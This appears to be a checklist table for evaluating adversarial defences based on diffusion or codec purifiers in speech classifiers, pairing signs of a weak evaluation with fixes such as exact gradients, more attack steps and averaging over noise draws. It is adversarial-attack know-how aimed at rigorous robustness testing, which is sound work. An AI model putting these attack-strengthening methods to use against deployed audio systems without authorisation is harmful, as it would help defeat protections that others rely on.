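
| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| The attack ignores the purifier | Compute gradients through the purifier and the model together |
| The test treats a diffusion purifier as if it returned its input unchanged | Recompute the steps and use exact gradients |
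| The test uses adjoint gradients although exact ones would fit in memory | Run both and report the stronger attack |
| The attack on a codec makes no progress at all | Pass the gradient through the codebook lookup, and add a query-based attack |
| An attack that only makes queries does about as well as one with gradients | Suspect the gradients before crediting the defence |
| Recordings that defeat plain noise also defeat the purifier more often than its own adaptive attack does | Report the higher failure rate |
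| Accuracy is still falling at the largest number of attack steps | Continue until it levels off, and for at least 100 steps |
| Each attack step uses a single noise draw | Average over about 20, and also try an attack that targets the vulnerable draws |
| The test purifies each attacked recording once | Purify it at least ten times with fresh noise, and count the recordings that ever fail |
| Accuracy stays high however large the perturbation | Look for a fault in the attack, since a large enough perturbation should always succeed |
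| All perturbations obey the same limit | Add an L2 limit, longer segments and perturbations that resemble speech |
| The authors chose the purification strength on the test recordings | Choose it on separate recordings and repeat the attack |
| The test has only 100 recordings | Use several hundred, and give the margin of error |
| A certificate comes from a different noise level or procedure from the deployed purifier | Do not apply it to the deployed system |
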